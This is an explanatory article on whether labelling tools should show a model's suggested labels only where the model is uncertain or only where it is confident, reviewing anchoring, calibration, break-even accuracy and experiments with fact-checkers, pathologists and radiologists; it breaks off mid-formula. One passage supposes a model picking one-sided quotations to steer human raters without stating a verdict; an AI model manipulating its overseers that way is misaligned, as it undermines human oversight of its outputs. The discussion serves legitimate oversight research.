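# Showing machine suggestions only on items where the model is uncertain

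## Machine suggestions, model confidence and the choice of when to show them

Data labelling is the work of attaching a judgement to each item in a collection, such as whether a video breaks a rule or which disease an X-ray shows. Companies and researchers use the labels to train machine-learning models, to test them, or to measure how common something is. The annotators who do this work may be crowd workers, clinicians or professional fact-checkers. Many labelling tools now show annotators a model's suggested label before they give their final answer. Suggestions often raise accuracy and can save time, but they also pull annotators' answers towards the model's, whether or not the model is right. One remedy is to show suggestions on only some items, usually chosen by how confident the model is. People who favour this remedy disagree about whether to show suggestions where the model is unsure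 or where it is sure.

### One video, from score to label

TikTok labels about 200,000 short videos a day, using a procedure described in *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It uses the labels to train the smaller models that moderate the platform and to measure how common each kind of violation is. A person takes 35 to 80 seconds to label a video. A large model takes under two seconds to estimate the probability that the video breaks a given rule, such as the one against clickbait. If the probability is above an upper threshold, TikTok accepts the label "violation" without human review, and if it is below a lower threshold, TikTok accepts "no violation" in the same way. A person labels the videos that fall between the two thresholds.

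Suppose the thresholds are 0.9 and 0.1 (invented figures) and the video scores 0.6. An annotator watches it and gives a label, which stands if it matches the model's. Otherwise, a second annotator breaks the tie. Chen and colleagues report that this arrangement cut human labour by 27% for sexually suggestive content, 52% for clickbait and 85% for misleading promotions. They define the saving as the largest share of videos the model can take over while overall quality remains at least as good as with purely manual labelling.

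In this workflow, the model's label is one vote, to be compared with the annotator's. A suggestion system changes only one step, by showing the annotator the model's label and confidence, such as "clickbait, 60%", beside the video before they answer. The gate is the rule that determines, for each item, whether the annotator sees the suggestion.

### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the model's probability that its own label is right. For a yes-or-no question, it can differ from the raw score. For example, a video that scores 0.03 for a violation gets the label "no violation" with 97% confidence. Confidence is lowest for items that score near 0.5.

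Language models that answer in words need another source of confidence. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, put each question to GPT-5-mini twenty times and took the most common answer. They asked the model for a probability each time and averaged those that came with the winning answer. On multiple-choice questions, they also measured confidence as the share of the twenty responses that agreed. Asking for a probability worked better than measuring agreement once they had corrected the numbers against known answers.

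That correction addresses calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the items to which it gives 70% confidence. Xu and colleagues used isotonic regression, which takes a sample of items with known answers and fits a rising curve from the model's confidence to its observed accuracy. If a model is badly calibrated, its accuracy on items at an 80% confidence threshold may be far from 80%.

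### Anchoring and reliance

Anchoring is the influence of a displayed suggestion on the annotator's answer, whether or not the suggestion is correct. It does harm when it leads to over-reliance, where the annotator follows a wrong suggestion on an item they would have got right alone. Under-reliance is the opposite failure, where the annotator rejects a correct suggestion and answers wrongly. Human-factors research has an older term for accepting wrong advice, "misuse", and one for rejecting correct advice, "disuse". *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* still uses both.

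Readers' accuracy can depend heavily on whether the suggestion is right. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The comparison doesn't include unaided readings, so some of the gap is help from the right suggestions.

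Counting over-reliance item by item can contradict the overall results. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point to experiments in which people with AI help do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which looks like too little reliance. Yet when researchers break down the errors, most of the loss comes from accepting wrong suggestions, which the usual definition counts as too much reliance. The contradiction arises because following a suggestion can be the better choice and still turn out wrong.

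Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree, and compare it with the rate for an ideally rational person who has the same information. They separate the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss from following it on the wrong items. A gate mostly targets the second kind of loss, since it does some of the sorting of items for the annotator. The item-by-item terms are still useful for describing single errors, but a count of those errors does not prove that annotators trust the model too much.

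### How far an answer moves

Numerical estimates make anchoring easier to measure, because an answer can move part of the way towards the suggestion. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Each expert judged 20 images alone, then judged them again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working cell detector, accurate on roughly half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

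The standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

An expert who first answered 40%, saw an AI estimate of 60% and then settled on 50% has moved half the distance to the AI's estimate, which gives the AI a weight of 0.5. A weight of zero means that the expert ignored the AI, and one means full adoption. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the AI's, and it falls outside the range from zero to one when the expert moves away from the AI's estimate or past it. Rosbach and colleagues therefore also fitted a regression that predicts the final estimate from the expert's first estimate, which got a weight of 0.55, and the AI's, which got 0.44. Without the countdown, the weights were 0.57 for the expert's first estimate and 0.41 for the AI's. With it, they were 0.50 and 0.48.

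These weights probably overstate the AI's influence on the experts. No group of experts repeated the task without the AI, and even an expert who never saw the AI's number would give second estimates that correlate with it, because both depend on the same cells. The difference between the two time conditions is better evidence, but first estimates were also less accurate under the countdown, which could by itself shift some weight to the AI.

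Anchoring on the AI's estimates reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But pathologists often need to know only whether tumour cells exceed 25%, the level that direct DNA sequencing requires, and on that measure anchoring did more harm than good. In 67 of 560 assisted judgements, experts moved their estimate across the 25% threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. There were 19 of these harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth with the countdown (27.8 points off, against 19.4).

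Experts distinguished better advice from worse to some extent. They gave the AI's number a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30, still well above zero, when it was further away. The missing control group matters here too, because a second look at a badly judged image will tend to produce an estimate nearer the truth with or without help.

Researchers can't measure distance between categories, so they measure agreement instead. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), for example, measures how much the overlap between human and model labels rises once annotators have seen the model's labels.

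### The policies

Five policies cover most of what people have proposed.

| Policy | Where the model is confident | Where the model is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain-only | No suggestion, or the model's label goes in automatically | Suggestion |
| Confident-only | Suggestion | No suggestion |
| Benefit-based gate | Suggestion if it is likely to improve this annotator's answer | Same test |
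| Show all | Suggestion | Suggestion |
| Show none until the annotator has answered | Suggestion after a first answer, which the annotator may revise | Same procedure |

Commercial annotation tools already commonly let users filter suggestions by model confidence. In Datature's *Model Assisted Labelling*, raising a threshold slider hides the less certain suggestions, leaving only the confident ones. Clarifai lets users display only predictions within a chosen probability range, so they can see either just the confident suggestions or just the uncertain ones. It also has a button that accepts every displayed suggestion at once.

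The benefit-based gate requires a forecast of what the annotator would answer with and without help, so a slider alone is not enough. It is related to "learning to defer", a family of methods that train a model to hand items to a person when the person would handle them better.

A tool can show every suggestion and still mark the uncertain ones. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), annotators reviewed a detector's predictions with cues marking those that were uncertain. The cues changed where annotators put their effort more than how much effort they made, and they brought no benefit on easy images, where the predictions were already good. *The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study of news classification, uses the answer-first procedure, in which annotators answer before seeing the AI's label and can then revise. This records what the annotator thought unaided, but the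 label can still influence the revised answer. Participants became more confident after seeing the AI's label whether or not it matched the reference label.

### Two meanings of "uncertain-only"

The first row of the table groups together two quite different systems, and much of the dispute arises because people have different ones in mind.

In one arrangement, nobody checks the items on which the model is confident. TikTok's procedure treats confident videos this way. Ground Truth, the labelling service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, labels an item automatically when its confidence meets a threshold and selects low-confidence items for human workers. Xu and colleagues kept the AI's answer on everything outside a low-confidence subset of 191 items. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) studies a close variant, in which a language model gives each label with a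 stated probability and a person checks selected items. Its guarantees on the error rate hold even when those probabilities are poorly calibrated.

In the other system, annotators label every item but see no suggestion on those where the model is confident. They therefore work without help on the items where the model's suggestions would most often be right, but the organisation gets a set of human labels that the model has not influenced.

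Suppose a model is confident on 600 of 1,000 items and right on 97% of those, while annotators working alone would get 92% right. Automatic labelling leaves 18 errors among the 600 and takes no annotator time. Unaided labelling leaves 48 errors and requires annotators to label all 600, so it has little to recommend it on these figures. But if the model's true accuracy on the confident items is only 85%, automatic labelling leaves 90 errors, and the labels themselves don't reveal the problem. Unaided annotators still make 48 errors, and their disagreements with the model would expose it. An organisation can get some of that protection with less work by checking a sample of the automatic labels. TikTok sends automatically accepted labels to quality checkers at the same rate as human ones.

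The usual objections to showing suggestions only on uncertain items are that it wastes the model's best suggestions and that it lets confident errors through unseen. The first applies when people label the confident items unaided, but not when the model labels them automatically, because its suggestions then go straight into the dataset. The second applies to automatic labelling and is much weaker when people label every item from scratch.

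### The break-even rule

Whether a suggestion is worth showing depends on how often it is right and on what annotators do with it. Take any set of items. Let a right suggestion raise the annotator's chance of a correct answer by g, compared with unaided accuracy on the same items, and let a wrong suggestion lower it by h. If suggestions are right on a share p of the set, the average change in accuracy from showing them is

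p × g − (1 − p) × h

This is positive when p × g exceeds (1 − p) × h, and rearranging gives the condition

p > h / (g + h)

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy. In an invented example, if a right suggestion raises annotators' accuracy by 10 percentage points and a wrong one lowers it by 30, break-even is 30/40, or 75%. If annotators see suggestions that are 80% accurate on 1,000 items, the 800 right ones add 80 correct answers and the 200 wrong ones remove 60, for a net gain of 20. At 70% accuracy, the suggestions add 70 correct answers and remove 90, so the annotators would have done better alone.

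*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* automation, a 2007 paper in human factors, also puts a threshold at about 75% reliability and notes that people may keep depending on a less reliable aid even when they would do better to ignore it. By the formula, 75% is the right threshold only where a wrong suggestion does three times as much harm as a right one does good. In the radiography experiment of *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points when it was right and lowered it by 4.8 when it was wrong, so the break-even point is about 26%. Among the students, the changes were 13.0 and 9.6 points, which raises the break-even point to about 42%. Participants committed to an answer before seeing the feedback, so the harm might be greater for people who see the suggestion first.

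If g and h were the same for every item, the confident-only policy would follow from the rule. With a calibrated model, one would calculate the break-even accuracy and show every suggestion whose confidence exceeds it. The case for the uncertain-only policy therefore depends either on g and h changing with confidence or on saved labour.

The gain from a right suggestion (g) and the loss from a wrong one (h) plausibly differ between confident and uncertain items. A right suggestion helps less when annotators are already accurate without it, and items that are easy for the model are often easy for people. Suppose that suggestions on confident items are 95% accurate, with g at 2 points and h at 40. The expected change in annotator accuracy is 1.9 minus 2.0, a loss of 0.1 points. If suggestions on uncertain items are only 60% accurate, but g is 30 and h is 20, the expected change is 18 minus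 8, a gain of 10 points. In this case, only the less accurate suggestions are worth showing. Other numbers reverse the result. If g is 10 on both kinds of item, and h is 40 on confident items and 30 on uncertain ones, showing suggestions gains 7.5 points on confident items and loses 6 on uncertain ones.

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of AI assistance on low-confidence test items, where the AI was right only 37.7% of the time. Assistance raised human accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the second change was too small to distinguish from zero. Weighting the two by how often each case occurred gives 9.9 points, which matches the overall rise from 28.4% to 38.3%. With no measurable harm from wrong suggestions, break-even accuracy is close to zero. But participants saw the model's two likeliest answers with an explanation of each, so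 a wrong first answer could come with a right second one. Wrong suggestions might well do more harm if the display showed only a single label. The display also mattered in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), where showing evidence without a verdict helped when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

Other experiments suggest more factors that change g and h. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* found that automated aids clearly helped on difficult versions of a shape-sorting task, which is consistent with a larger g on hard items. The annotator's own confidence also matters. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence before seeing the AI's answer was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting an answer that conflicted with the person's own. A suggestion is therefore less likely to correct or mislead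 a confident annotator, which shrinks both g and h.

Displaying the confidence figure can itself change how people respond. Participants in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) judged whether statements were truthful or deceptive. With a low-accuracy model, they tended to move further from the AI's verdict as its stated confidence rose. A team that measures g and h on its uncertain items therefore cannot assume the same values for its confident ones, and has to measure them on both kinds of item.

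## The case for showing suggestions where the model is uncertain

People who favour the uncertain-only policy usually combine it with automatic labelling. The model labels the items where it is confident and more accurate than annotators, which frees annotators to work on the items where it is unsure. Annotators make many mistakes on these items when they work alone, so suggestions could improve their answers more.

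Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind make this argument about supervising AI systems whose output is hard for people to check. They call dividing items between people and AI "hybridization", and the help AI gives people "rater assistance". Their case depends on people and AI having different strengths, so that one is often right where the other is wrong.

A model's suggestions are most often wrong on the items where it is unsure, which is an obvious objection to showing them there. DeepMind's general safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), recommends both methods but warns that an annotator who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it, which would defeat the purpose of asking a person. The DeepMind team therefore tested many kinds of help, including some that leave out the model's answer.

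### Labelling the confident items automatically

The first half of the argument is better established. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes confidence-based review as the dominant way of combining language models with human annotators, and cites cost reductions of 50% to 96% from having people re-label only the items the model is least confident about.

Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, turn the idea into a procedure with a guarantee. The user chooses the share of wrong labels they can tolerate, such as 5%, and an acceptable risk of exceeding it. Experts label a random sample of the items. For each possible threshold u, the procedure uses the sample to estimate

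L(u) = share of all items on which the model is wrong and its uncertainty is at most u

L(u) can only grow as u rises, because a higher threshold accepts more of the model's labels. To account for sampling error, the procedure uses a cautious upper limit on L(u) and sets the threshold at the first point where that limit exceeds the tolerated share. It keeps the model's labels for every item below the threshold, and experts label the rest. In a dataset of 10,000 items with a 5% tolerance, the procedure can accept the model's labels until they might contain more than 500 errors. The guarantee doesn't require good confidence scores, but bad ones reduce the number of labels the procedure can accept.

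With a 5% tolerance and labels from the language model GPT-4o, the procedure saved 14% of expert labels on the political bias of news articles, 18% on misinformation and 28% on headlines about global warming. With an image classifier, it saved 60% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Accepting every label with more than 90% confidence would have saved 63% on the headlines, but about 10% of the resulting labels would have been wrong. Candès and colleagues also trained a router to choose between GPT-4o and a second language model for each article, which raised the saving on political bias to 42%.

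Extra computing can also be worthwhile on the uncertain items. Chen and colleagues took the videos to which a first model gave a middling score and had a slower AI agent label them again. The agent can consult earlier decisions and zoom in on parts of a frame. On sexually suggestive content, accuracy was 71.0% with the first model alone, 79.0% when the agent labelled every video, and 82.4% with the two combined.

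These results support automatic labelling, but they don't show that annotators need suggestions on the remaining items. The guarantee from Candès and colleagues treats the expert's label as correct by definition, so it doesn't address how often annotators mislabel the difficult items or whether a suggestion would help them.

### People and AI on 1,918 sentences

Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and their DeepMind colleagues tested both halves of the argument in *Human-AI Complementarity*. The task was to judge whether a sentence from an answer by Google's Gemini chatbot was factually accurate. The team used 1,918 sentences from real conversations and took the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as the correct answer for each.

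The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with extra training for the task. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, copied relevant quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave an overall verdict. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded outputs that failed a format check, which left about 33 on average. The most common verdict became the AI's label, and the share of remaining outputs with that verdict became its confidence. For example, if the verdict was "accurate" in 24 of 33 outputs, the label was "accurate" with 73% confidence.

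In the first round, 475 people recruited online judged the sentences without help. They were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% of the time by majority vote, while the AI was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was unsure, with confidence of 0.62 or less, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI's labels for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%.

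The gain is small because only 280 of the sentences, or 15%, went to people. The reported figures imply that the AI was right on about 92% of the other 1,638, which leaves around 125 errors that no annotator had a chance to correct. Even if people had answered all 280 correctly, overall accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%.

The team also chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave close to the highest combined accuracy on the same sentences they used to measure the gain. Some of the 1.6-point gain may therefore come from fitting the threshold to those sentences. A range of thresholds below 0.74 beat the AI alone, so the result doesn't depend on one exact value, but the team had no separate data to test how much of the gain would remain on new sentences.

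Xu and colleagues did set their thresholds on separate data, and found almost no benefit from combining human and AI answers. Across eight datasets, the best combination scored 69.3%, against 68.9% for the AI alone, and their experiment was far too small to confirm that difference. People did worse than the AI even on the items where it was least confident, and they only matched it when shown its two most likely answers. The AI was better overall in both experiments, but unaided people beat it on the uncertain items only in DeepMind's. An organisation needs to check how people compare with the AI on uncertain items in its own task before it sends those items to annotators, with or without help.

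### What the annotators saw

In the second round, the DeepMind team compared an unaided group with nine groups that saw different parts of the AI's output. Each group had about 72 people, and nobody took part in more than one. Participants judged the 611 sentences on which the AI's confidence was at most 0.75, and the team compared the groups on the same 280 as before.

One group saw only the AI's search results, and another also saw the quotations that the AI had selected as evidence. Six groups saw various combinations of the AI's evidence and reasoning, its verdict and its confidence, ranging from the verdict alone to everything. The last group saw a "debate", two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts.

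Unaided annotators were right 67.3% of the time. Search results with quotations raised this to 73.3%, the only statistically significant improvement. Accuracy was 68.7% with search results alone and 64.9% with the debate. Annotators may have ignored both of these, since neither changed their accuracy much whether the AI was right or wrong. The debate also had twice as much text as the next longest display.

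Splitting the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right shows why most displays achieved so little.

| What annotators saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% (implied by the other figures) | 69.8% |

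The display with reasoning and a verdict helped most when the AI was right, adding about 15 points, but that display subtracted about 16 when the AI was wrong. By the break-even rule, such suggestions must be right about 53% of the time to do no net harm. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Quotations added only 8 points when the AI was right, but they did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

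Annotators over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict with either its reasoning or a confidence figure. When they saw only the verdict, their accuracy on the AI's mistakes also fell, but by too little to rule out chance. They over-relied on the AI even though the interface warned them in several places that the material could be misleading. The team also offered some annotators a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right. Among these annotators, those who saw the reasoning and verdict still did much worse on the AI's mistakes than those who worked unaided.

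The same figures suggest that reasoning with a verdict would work better than quotations once the AI was right about 74% of the time, if the effects in the table stayed the same. The team found that some fuller displays beat quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident. But on those sentences the AI alone was more accurate than annotators with any kind of help, so automatic labelling would have been better still.

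The advantage of quotations is less certain than it looks in the table. The team compared nine displays with the same unaided group, and even if none of them had an effect, a result this strong would occur by chance in up to about one experiment in five. Quotations clearly beat only two of the other displays, the debate and the verdict with a confidence figure. Among annotators offered the bonus, the gain from quotations shrank from 6.0 points to 3.5, which could be due to chance.

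It is also unclear why quotations did no harm when the AI was wrong. The team sorted sentences by the AI's final verdict, and an AI can find good evidence but still reach the wrong verdict. In those cases, annotators may have read accurate quotations and reached the right verdict themselves.

To measure the effect on the whole dataset, the team collected enough additional answers from annotators who saw quotations to take majority votes. These votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, 2 points higher than with unaided annotators and 3.6 points higher than with the AI alone. But people who had taken part before could join this round, so some of the 2-point gain over unaided annotators probably came from practice.

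### The effect of practice

In a third round, which allowed a fairer comparison, the team tested an unaided group alongside groups given three kinds of help. The annotators came from the same pool as before and had by then done more fact-checking. On the 280 uncertain sentences, individual accuracy without help had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. Quotations no longer measurably improved accuracy. The fullest display, which showed evidence, reasoning, a verdict and confidence, lowered it to 70.0%.

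| Labels used for the 280 uncertain sentences | Overall accuracy, third round |
|---|---|
| AI's own labels | 87.7% |
| Unaided annotators | 90.3% |
| Annotators with search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| Annotators with the fullest display | 88.9% |

All the annotators in this table worked in the same period, and the benefit of quotations was only 0.2 points. Sending the uncertain sentences to people still improved accuracy, since even the group with the worst display was more accurate on them than the AI. But help added almost nothing once annotators were experienced.

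A likely explanation is that experienced annotators had become better at finding and weighing evidence themselves, so the AI's quotations added less. The team didn't decide who practised, so a change in who chose to take part could also explain some of the rise. Either way, a display that helps a new group of crowd workers may be useless or even harmful to the same people some months later. Every display also slowed annotators down, so one that no longer improves accuracy still takes extra time.

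### Labels and explanations for re-annotation

An earlier paper, *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024), tested a different way of choosing the items. A large language model labels every item and explains each label. A second model, the verifier, then scores the labels, and people relabel the lowest-scoring items.

The verifier uses 150 measurements. Seventy describe the text, such as how readable it is, and seven describe the label, including the probability the language model gave it. The other 73 describe the explanation, such as whether it is sufficient to support the label. The research lab Megagon reports that the verifier found wrong labels better than the language model's own probabilities did. The verifier can therefore send an item to people even when the language model was confident, if the explanation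 looks weak.

Wang and colleagues then compared three displays for re-annotators: no help, the language model's label, and the label with its explanation. One task used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which annotators decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. On this task, re-annotators were more accurate with the label and explanation than with the label alone or no help. On the other task, identifying the stance a text takes, the choice of display made no significant difference.

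The effect of suggestions depended on whether they were right, much as in DeepMind's results. When the language model was right, annotators became more accurate as they saw more of its output. When it was wrong, seeing its label made them less accurate, and adding an explanation written to justify the label neither reduced the harm nor increased it.

The SNLI result shows that a label with an explanation can help on items that a system has flagged as doubtful. Unlike fact-checking, the SNLI task has no outside sources to quote, because each pair of sentences already contains everything the annotator needs. In video moderation, the closest equivalent to a quotation might be the relevant rule, a few earlier decisions or an enlarged part of a frame. Chen and colleagues' agent already uses all of these to reach its own labels, but they didn't test whether showing them would help people.

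### A verdict or material for a judgement

Other research suggests that people use evidence when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people a claim with an AI's verdict and confidence, and let them open two source documents on the same screen. Participants had to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. They reported relying on the documents in 67.8% of decisions and on the verdict in 41.1%. In pilot sessions, people asked to judge the claims themselves often read the documents and ignored the AI. However, everyone in the main experiment saw the verdict, so the experiment didn't test the effect of the documents alone. Participants still accepted the AI's verdict in 35.7% of the cases where it was wrong.

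Evidence can also mislead people. Some of Warren and colleagues' participants treated statistics as a sign of a trustworthy source, although the researchers had removed all information about the documents' sources. In DeepMind's experiment, the quotations came word for word from web pages, but the AI chose them. A model that picks one-sided quotations could steer an annotator without stating a verdict.

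The review *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion from the DeepMind and Xu experiments that showing people the model's answers causes over-reliance on the low-confidence items where human input matters most. DeepMind's results support this for verdicts that come with reasoning or a confidence figure. Xu and colleagues' results support it less well, because wrong suggestions did no measurable harm in their experiment. Participants tended to fix on the AI's first answer even when the second was correct, but this mostly meant they failed to correct the AI's mistakes, which is a weaker finding than being led into new ones.

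Xu and colleagues also tried giving people part of the work instead of a final answer. The AI split each question into smaller ones, people answered those where its confidence was below 80%, and the AI combined the results. On the low-confidence items, accuracy rose by 25 points for questions about long texts but fell by 41.7 points for graduate-level science questions. It didn't change on the three tests of spotting deception, because the AI's smaller questions covered the topic of the conversation and not whether anyone was being deceptive. The effect sizes are rough because the groups of items are small, but withholding the final answer is clearly not enough to make help useful.

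For uncertain items, the evidence favours showing annotators material that helps them judge over showing them a verdict, mainly because a wrong verdict can do serious harm. There is less evidence that such material helps, since it comes from one fact-checking task and from annotators who were new to it. Experienced annotators did as well on that task without help, so a team that employs them has good reason to send them the uncertain items without a suggestion.

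## The case for showing suggestions where the model is confident

The confident-only policy, which hides the model's label on uncertain items, appeals mainly to organisations, such as hospitals, that want a person to judge every item and so can't accept the model's labels automatically.

On a yes-or-no question, a label with 52% confidence is barely better than a coin flip, and an annotator who knows anything about the question should almost ignore it. But people rely on suggestions most when they are unsure, and the items that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. Annotators therefore tend to see the worst suggestions when they are most willing to accept them.

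The comparison with a coin flip is weaker when there are many possible labels. A model that is right 40% of the time when choosing among ten labels does far better than chance, and perhaps better than the annotator. On Xu and colleagues' low-confidence items, the AI was usually wrong but still helped people, because they did even worse alone.

### Uncertain wildlife photographs

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) was an early test of the argument. The task was to say whether a photograph from a motion-triggered camera in the Serengeti contained an animal. Heat and wind set off these cameras so often that about seven in ten pictures contain none.

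A model scored each picture, and the system left the decision to a person when the score fell in a middle band. The team chose the band to make the combined system as accurate as possible while sending only about 1% of pictures to people. On a test set of about 150,000 pictures, the model was right on 97.8% of those outside the band and on 57.7% of the 1,297 inside it.

The team then asked 198 people to judge 80 of the deferred pictures. Each person saw 20 pictures with no information from the model, 20 with a message that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both.

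| | No prediction | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No deferral message | 58.4% right | about 56.5% right |
| Deferral message | 61.9% right | about 59% right |

The figures in the right-hand column follow from averages the team reports. Overall, the deferral message raised accuracy by 3 points and the prediction lowered it by 2.4. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the message made people concentrate harder by implying that the picture was difficult, but they didn't analyse how long people took.

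Without the deferral message, a right prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. With those effects, showing predictions helps on average only if the model is right more than about 63% of the time, which is 8.7 / (5.1 + 8.7). The team chose equal numbers of right and wrong predictions for the experiment, so the model was right on only 50% of the 80 pictures. It was right on 57.7% of all the deferred pictures, and at that rate the same effects would imply a loss of about 0.7 points instead of the 1.8 in the experiment.

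The model is 97.8% accurate outside the band, far above 63%, which seems to favour showing its confident predictions. This is an extrapolation, because nobody in the experiment judged those pictures. It can't be exactly right, because individual volunteers already agreed with the consensus label on about 97% of pictures in the wider collection, leaving little room for a gain of 5.1 points. If a right prediction added only 1 point on the confident pictures, showing predictions would still help unless a wrong one subtracted more than about 44 points.

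The experiment may also overstate how much people trust uncertain predictions. The model was right on nine of the ten practice pictures, so participants had reason to expect a much better model than the one they got. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the results would hold for other datasets or for people with more expertise. Two Serengeti experts who took the same survey also did better with the deferral message, but the other effects differed somewhat. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that, among clinicians, withholding predictions offset only part of the harm from inaccurate AI and led to more missed conditions.

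### Why wrong predictions had more effect

For each picture, Bondi and colleagues measured how much more often people agreed with the model when they could see its prediction. Agreement rose by 8 points on average, by 11.6 points when people were unsure of their own judgement, and by 4.5 points when they were sure. This fits the assumption behind the confident-only policy that predictions sway people more when they are unsure.

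People were about as willing to follow wrong predictions as right ones, but more people would have disagreed with the wrong ones on their own. Without seeing the prediction, 69.6% of people agreed with the model where it was right and 44.9% where it was wrong. So a right prediction could change the answers of only about 30% of people, while a wrong one could change those of about 55%. Dividing the changes in accuracy by these shares suggests that, in both cases, about one in six of the people who would have disagreed with the model switched to its answer.

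This leads to a simple rule. A suggestion can add a correct answer only where the model is right and the annotator would have been wrong. It can remove one only where the model is wrong and the annotator would have been right. The difference between the shares of these two kinds of item is the difference between the model's accuracy and the annotator's. If a fraction s of would-be dissenters switch, whether or not the model is right, then

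change in accuracy = s × (model's accuracy − unaided accuracy)

For the deferred pictures, the rule predicts a change of one-sixth of (50 − 58.4), or −1.4 points, close to the observed −1.8. The rule also explains why Xu and colleagues' participants could gain from an AI that was usually wrong.

The rule fails when annotators can tell good suggestions from bad. DeepMind's fact-checking experiment showed people the AI's verdict with quotations and reasoning. This display corrected about half of the people who would otherwise have been wrong when the AI was right, and misled only about a quarter of those who would otherwise have been right when the AI was wrong. People's accuracy rose slightly, although the AI was less accurate than unaided people on the sentences tested.

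Where the rule does hold, suggestions improve accuracy only if the model is more accurate than the annotator, and in those cases automatic labelling improves it more. Suppose the model is 95% accurate on confident items, annotators are 90% accurate alone, and annotators who disagree with the model switch to its label one time in six. Showing the suggestion raises accuracy to about 90.8%, but accepting the model's label without asking anyone would give 95%. The confident-only policy therefore needs another reason to keep people involved, such as a legal requirement or evidence that they catch the model's mistakes.

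### Radiologists with an AI's probabilities

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty in a much larger experiment with professionals. In it, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The AI was CheXpert, an image model from 2019 that gives a probability for each of several conditions. The team randomly varied whether radiologists saw these probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Radiologists gave their own probability for each condition and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The team averaged the judgements of five chest specialists to get the reference answers.

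The main results cover two broad categories: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw CheXpert's probabilities, their own moved 18.3% closer to CheXpert's but, on average, no closer to the reference answers. Seeing the clinical history, which CheXpert never used, reduced the average distance between the radiologists' probabilities and the reference answers by 4%.

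Although the AI's help had no effect on average, it improved radiologists' assessments when the AI gave a condition a probability below 20%, and made them worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. A policy of showing only confident suggestions would exploit this pattern. However, the clear benefit came only when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. Few patients had probabilities above 80%, so the experiment provided little evidence about confident warnings. A moderation team therefore could not assume that "almost certainly a violation" would help annotators as much as "almost certainly fine".

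The effect of the AI's help also depended on the radiologists' own confidence. It improved their assessments when they were unsure and worsened them when they were already confident that nothing was wrong. Relying on the AI when unsure therefore helped on average in this experiment, but assessments suffered when the AI was also unsure or when the radiologist needed no help. A rule that shows or hides suggestions based only on the model's confidence can prevent the first problem but misses much of the second.

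### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm from uncertain predictions to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own. They also treated the two as independent, although they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray.

The team estimated how radiologists combined the two sources using log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by one minus that probability:

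log-odds with AI = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × AI's evidence

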